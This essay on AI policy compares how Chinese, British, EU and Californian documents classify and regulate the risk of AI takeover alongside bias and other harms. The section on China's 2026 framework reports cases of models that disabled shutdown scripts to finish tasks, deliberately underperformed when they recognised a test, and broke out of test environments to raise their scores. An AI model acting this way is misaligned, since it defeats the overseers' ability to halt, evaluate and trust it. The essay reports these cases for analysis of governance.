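A developer who leaves the risk section of a model card blank usually faces no penalty. Governments can change that by attaching duties to a risk. Their documents can be compared by what officials call the risk of an AI takeover, which other risks they group with it, and what they ask anyone to do about it. If calling extreme risks "ethical" leads the wrong people to handle them with the wrong methods, a government that classifies a takeover as an ethical risk should end up with measures designed for problems like bias. China classified it that way in 2024, so its documents are the clearest test.

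### "Ethical risks" in China's 2024 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts the dangers of AI into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from its use. TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and it works under the country's internet regulator. It divided application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks, and put three dangers under the last heading:

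- AI could make discrimination worse and widen the "intelligence divide" between regions.
- AI could upset the traditional social order by reshaping industries and changing people's views on work, having children and education.
- AI could become uncontrollable by acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans".

This official document uses "ethical risk" in the broad sense, and the committee considered an AI takeover under that heading. The Chinese word for ethics, *lunli*, may have made this easier. It refers to the principles of human relationships, which an AI system that ruled over people would upset more than anything else on the list.

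Section 4.2.4, on countermeasures for ethical risks, has only two items. The first is for developers to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation and so on. The second is to have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems that serve key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure, and public safety and health. A table at the end of the framework matches every risk to its countermeasures. It lists the data filtering for discrimination, both items for disruption of the social order, and only the emergency controls for uncontrollable AI.

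This duty is poorly suited to an AI takeover because it depends on where people use a system, not on what the system can do. A power company would need emergency controls for a simple program that forecasts demand, while a laboratory testing a far more capable model in its own data centre might not. Emergency controls also help only while people can still use them. The duty is much better suited to a hospital diagnostic system that breaks down.

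TC260 wants the authorities to register AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and the framework's table applies this measure to all application risks, including a takeover. TC260 also advises developers to be able to restore an earlier version of a product, and advises users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be ready to go back to manual methods. But the table matches emergency drills to risks such as backdoors and supply-chain failures, not to uncontrollable AI. It also lists the measure that includes ethics reviews under faults in models and algorithms, not under "ethical risks".

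TC260 addressed the pathogen risk on the company's register better. It listed help with biological weapons under "real-world risks" and asked providers to remove features that people might abuse and to trace how people use their systems. It also asked developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. Someone who blames the label could cite this contrast, since the risk with a practical-sounding heading got practical measures.

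However, the framework also pairs risks with poorly fitting measures under other headings. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, a "cyberspace risk", the table lists only protection against tampering with the model, which doesn't stop an attacker from using an intact one. For the disruption of the social order, it lists data filtering, which seems unlikely to change people's views on having children. The weak measure for a takeover is therefore not good evidence against calling that risk "ethical".

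A simpler explanation is that TC260 saw a takeover as a distant problem, since it described the risk as AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank later acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. People who reason this way would probably propose weak measures against a takeover whatever heading they put it under.

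### What changed in 2025

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, adding a third class, "derivative risks", for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) lists risks in this class, including falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on human-like products. The class also includes the possibility that AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires resources and self-awareness, and ends up "vying with humanity for control".

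After it was moved out of the 2024 list, the takeover was still grouped with ethical problems such as discrimination, now under derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes derivative risks as including "ethical concerns such as bias amplification". The takeover was now also grouped with problems such as water shortages.

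The measures changed much more than the grouping. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Preventing loss of control also became one of the framework's governing principles. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to roll a system back to an earlier version, though TC260 had already recommended something similar in 2024.

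Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This partly corrects the earlier mistake of attaching controls only to certain sectors, because a model can now count as riskier simply for being very capable.

Comparing the two versions gives a rough test of whether the "ethical" label held back stronger measures. The same committee considered the same danger and grouped it with many of the same problems, but recommended stronger measures a year later. The obvious difference is the committee's view of the technology. Jiang reports that its preface described recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation". Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who thought one of the most important changes was that existential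 risks had entered policy considerations. TC260 expanded nearly every part of the framework, so the comparison is imperfect, but the word "ethical" seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle to stronger measures.

### Loss of control in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, covers loss of control under several headings. Its introduction to the risk categories still classes an escape from human control as a derivative risk, alongside effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethical norms. But the framework now lists the early signs of such an escape among the inherent risks. Its "model safety" heading includes, along with made-up answers, models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions.

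A box in the text lists cases from industry reports. Some models refused users' orders to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and safety evaluations harder to trust. The behaviour also casts doubt on the previous year's one-click controls, which give little protection if a model can disable them.

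The application risks TC260 lists include AI agents that decide on their own to attack a computer system because this would help them complete a legitimate task. The framework also has an appendix on managing agent risks, and its preface calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

A report of a disabled shutdown script is more useful to engineers than a warning about self-aware machines. Supporters of a separate name for existential risk want roughly this treatment, and TC260 adopted it without giving existential risk its own class. The committee has classed algorithmic bias as an inherent risk since 2024, so it now treats both bias and disobedience as technical faults that can also have much wider consequences.

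But anyone who reads only one heading misses the risks filed under the others, so someone responsible for derivative risks might never learn about the shutdown scripts. By contrast, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper that compares several frameworks, has a class called "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" for severe consequences that are difficult to reverse. The class includes both AI that exceeds effective human control and AI that makes dangerous capabilities easier to obtain, so it would put the takeover and the pathogen together.

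The headings in the English text can mislead. The contents page of version 3.0 translates the same Chinese word as "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another. The Chinese word only means that one thing arises from another, but "secondary" could suggest that an escape from human control is minor.

None of the three versions is binding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists version 2.0 as voluntary guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says version 3.0 is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly. Within four months of the 2024 framework, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect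 by October 2025.

The labels reflect the government's priorities. Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They also suggest that the party has a political reason to worry about an AI takeover, because AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too. A government that thinks this way has little reason to separate threats to humanity from threats to public order, and TC260 put them side by side in 2024.

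### Ethics reviews with legal backing

The safety frameworks remain voluntary, but China has made ethics reviews compulsory for many AI projects. The *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), a draft from the industry ministry (MIIT) and ten other bodies, covers research and development that could threaten health, dignity, public order, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, hospitals and companies with the means to do so must set up ethics committees that include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee has 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes, and can later suspend or end the project if the risks grow.

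The draft requires reviewers to examine fairness, transparency and accountability. They must also check "controllability and trustworthiness", which includes whether users can guide a system and intervene in its basic operations. Ten government departments issued the final version in April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists the final version's main concerns as human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness.

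Some projects need a further review by outside experts. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, these projects include systems that strongly influence people's behaviour or mental state, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems in "safety-critical scenarios". The company's chatbot could fall into the first group. A model that might seize control would qualify only if it were also used somewhere safety-critical, so the rules still focus on where a system is used, as the 2024 framework did. The authorities may skip the outside review if another approval process already covers ethics.

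In China, the compulsory procedure comes under the heading of "ethics" and covers human control, which is almost the reverse of what the complaint about the label predicts. The reviews may still be weak in practice. A committee inside a company judges its own employer's projects, and the rules add no new penalties, although the authorities can punish violations under existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. An ethics officer in Britain or California would face the same conflict of interest, whatever the committee was called.

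In May 2026 TC260 also published voluntary guidelines on the "ethics-safety" of AI applications, a term that combines the two names. In its official explanation, TC260 (2026) lists six kinds of impact, in this order: the "challenge to human dominance", public order, over-reliance, discrimination, life and privacy, and the environment. The minimum requirements are to keep humans in control, prevent the misuse of data and pay attention to vulnerable groups. Providers should also let people opt out and be able to intervene in an emergency. The order of the list is not necessarily a ranking, but "ethics" here clearly includes a loss of control.

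Overall, the Chinese case counts against the idea that the word itself leads to bad policy measures. Officials' beliefs about how soon AI might escape control, along with the party's interest in keeping order, explain the changes better.

### From safety to security in Britain

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025, the government changed the institute's remit, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute.

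Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that it better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also argued that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation, though he cited no survey.

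Kyle assigned bias to his department, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways of reducing discrimination. He did not say that bias was unimportant, but the competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, whereas the institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. That difference in funding makes the move look more like a demotion than a transfer of responsibility.

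Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He warned that the narrower approach could leave out a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, replied in effect that little had changed, since it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described what the institute was already doing, and the government had promised broader work in 2023 than the institute went on to do.

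The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. "Bias" and "freedom of speech" were both sensitive subjects in Washington. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle did not give diplomacy as a reason.

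The organisation had once promised to study both bias and extinction. It dropped bias and took up fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, and Kyle created a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He separated crime and threats to the state from unfairness, rather than present dangers from future ones, so the change supports the distraction argument less than it first seems to.

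An AI takeover fits awkwardly under "security", since that word usually implies an enemy. Kyle raised it near the end of his letter, after weapons, hackers and criminals. Citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. The institute has continued to work on the problem, launching a £15 million fund in July 2025 for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control.

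The new label may eventually influence whom the institute hires and which projects it turns down. But it did not cause the institute to drop its work on bias, because ministers chose the name and the narrower remit together, for the same political reasons.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act calls the gravest dangers of general-purpose AI models "systemic risks", rather than "ethical" or "existential" ones. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely as other companies build on the model.

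The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The definition does not require a risk to be irreversible or to kill anyone. Examples in the Act's introductory text include major accidents, help with weapons, models that copy themselves, failure to align models with human intentions, and harmful bias. The AI ethics and AI safety communities could therefore both find their main concerns on one list, under a name not associated with either community.

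The list narrowed when experts turned the law into a Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights were on a separate list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil-society groups objected that this made protecting rights optional.

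The final Code of July 2025 has four risks that a developer must always assess:

- cyber offence, meaning AI that helps with attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Fundamental rights returned in a weaker form, as one of five areas in which developers must look for further systemic risks. A developer has to consider whether its model might discriminate on a large scale, but it can conclude that this is not a systemic risk. It cannot reach that conclusion about loss of control without carrying out the full assessment.

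There is a legal argument for treating them differently. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but much simpler software can discriminate, as Amazon's recruiting tool did. The Act also has separate rules for hiring tools, which it classes as "high-risk" systems. Those rules, however, mainly concern a particular tool and the employer that uses it. If thousands of employers used products built on the same biased model, one applicant could face the same bias everywhere she applied. The definition of systemic risk seems written to cover harm that spreads this way as companies build on a model.

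In Europe, every draft used the heading "systemic risk" while the risks listed under it changed, so the label cannot explain the outcome. The drafters' reading of the law and the pressure on them from industry, governments and civil society explain it better. The vagueness of "systemic" still mattered, because the word could cover almost any large-scale harm and so left whoever wrote the list to decide what to include.

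The Code and California's law both name loss of control as a risk, but this does not settle what developers have to look for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither defines the term completely enough for consistent oversight. For AI systems that a company uses internally, the paper proposes that control is lost when people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" what the AI does. For example, a company might still be able to shut down its coding agents after they have made too many changes for anyone to check or undo. The company would have lost control by the paper's definition, though perhaps not by the Code's.

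### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California and New York use the word "catastrophic", and they attach numbers to it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

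- gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a slightly higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act uses California's figures.

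| Threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| "Catastrophe" in Saeri and colleagues' survey | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |
| "Catastrophic" for Grey and Segerie | About 800 million affected | None |
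| Human extinction | About 8 billion killed | None |

A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and in 2024 the United States had 27 weather disasters that each cost at least $1 billion. Saeri and colleagues' threshold is 20,000 times the legal minimum number of deaths, and extinction would kill 160 million times that minimum. A company that has assessed "catastrophic risk" under these laws may therefore not have assessed the risk of extinction.

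A low threshold is still sensible for a law, because regulators want to hear about a dangerous model long before it could threaten humanity, and a court can count deaths and dollars. The law also covers extinction, which is well above the threshold. But it has no higher threshold at which the duties become stricter. A developer has to describe how it deals with catastrophic risk, and its duties are the same whether the risk is to 60 people or to everyone.

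Requiring a single incident also excludes some existential risks. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would result from many separate harms, and gradual disempowerment might involve no incident. Even a sudden takeover could fall outside the definition if the AI system hurt nobody and damaged little property, although a court might count the seizure of companies and bank accounts as a loss of property.

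California's law mostly requires disclosure. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally escapes their control. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt and the law's threshold for catastrophic harm is not met, provided that the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

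Earlier bills in both states contained stricter requirements that did not become law. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 concerned mass casualties or $500 million in damage and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

Those bills used "critical harm" where the final laws use "catastrophic risk", which sounds at least as serious. The duties still became lighter, but that had much more to do with governors wanting to keep AI companies in their states, and with companies lobbying against the bills, than with the wording. A separate name for extreme risk may have helped get it into law at all, but the final laws do not require a reliable way to switch the model off, which is the measure most relevant to a takeover.

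California also offers some evidence against the fear that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In October, about two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. State rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect the same month.

### Where the four entries would go

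The company's ethics officer would find that no two of these governments file the four entries in the same way.

| Entry | China's safety frameworks | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Inherent risk, as a fault in the algorithm | Outside its focus | High-risk system, but not one of the Code's four risks | No |
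| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Closest match: emotional dependence, a derivative risk | Not mentioned in Kyle's letter | Only if the developer identifies it as a further systemic risk | No, but a separate law covers companion chatbots |
| Help in designing a pathogen | Application risk | Central to its work | One of the four | Yes, above the threshold |
| AI system that seizes control | Derivative risk, with early signs among inherent and application risks | Included, as a risk "from the models themselves" | One of the four | Yes, above the threshold |

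The takeover appears in all four columns, although no heading in the table contains the word "existential". The hiring tool is missing from two of them, but its bias can still be illegal in those places. A rejected applicant can sue under the Equality Act 2010 in Britain or under state employment law in California. But she would first have to discover that software had rejected her, and the institute with the staff and equipment to test such software no longer looks for bias.
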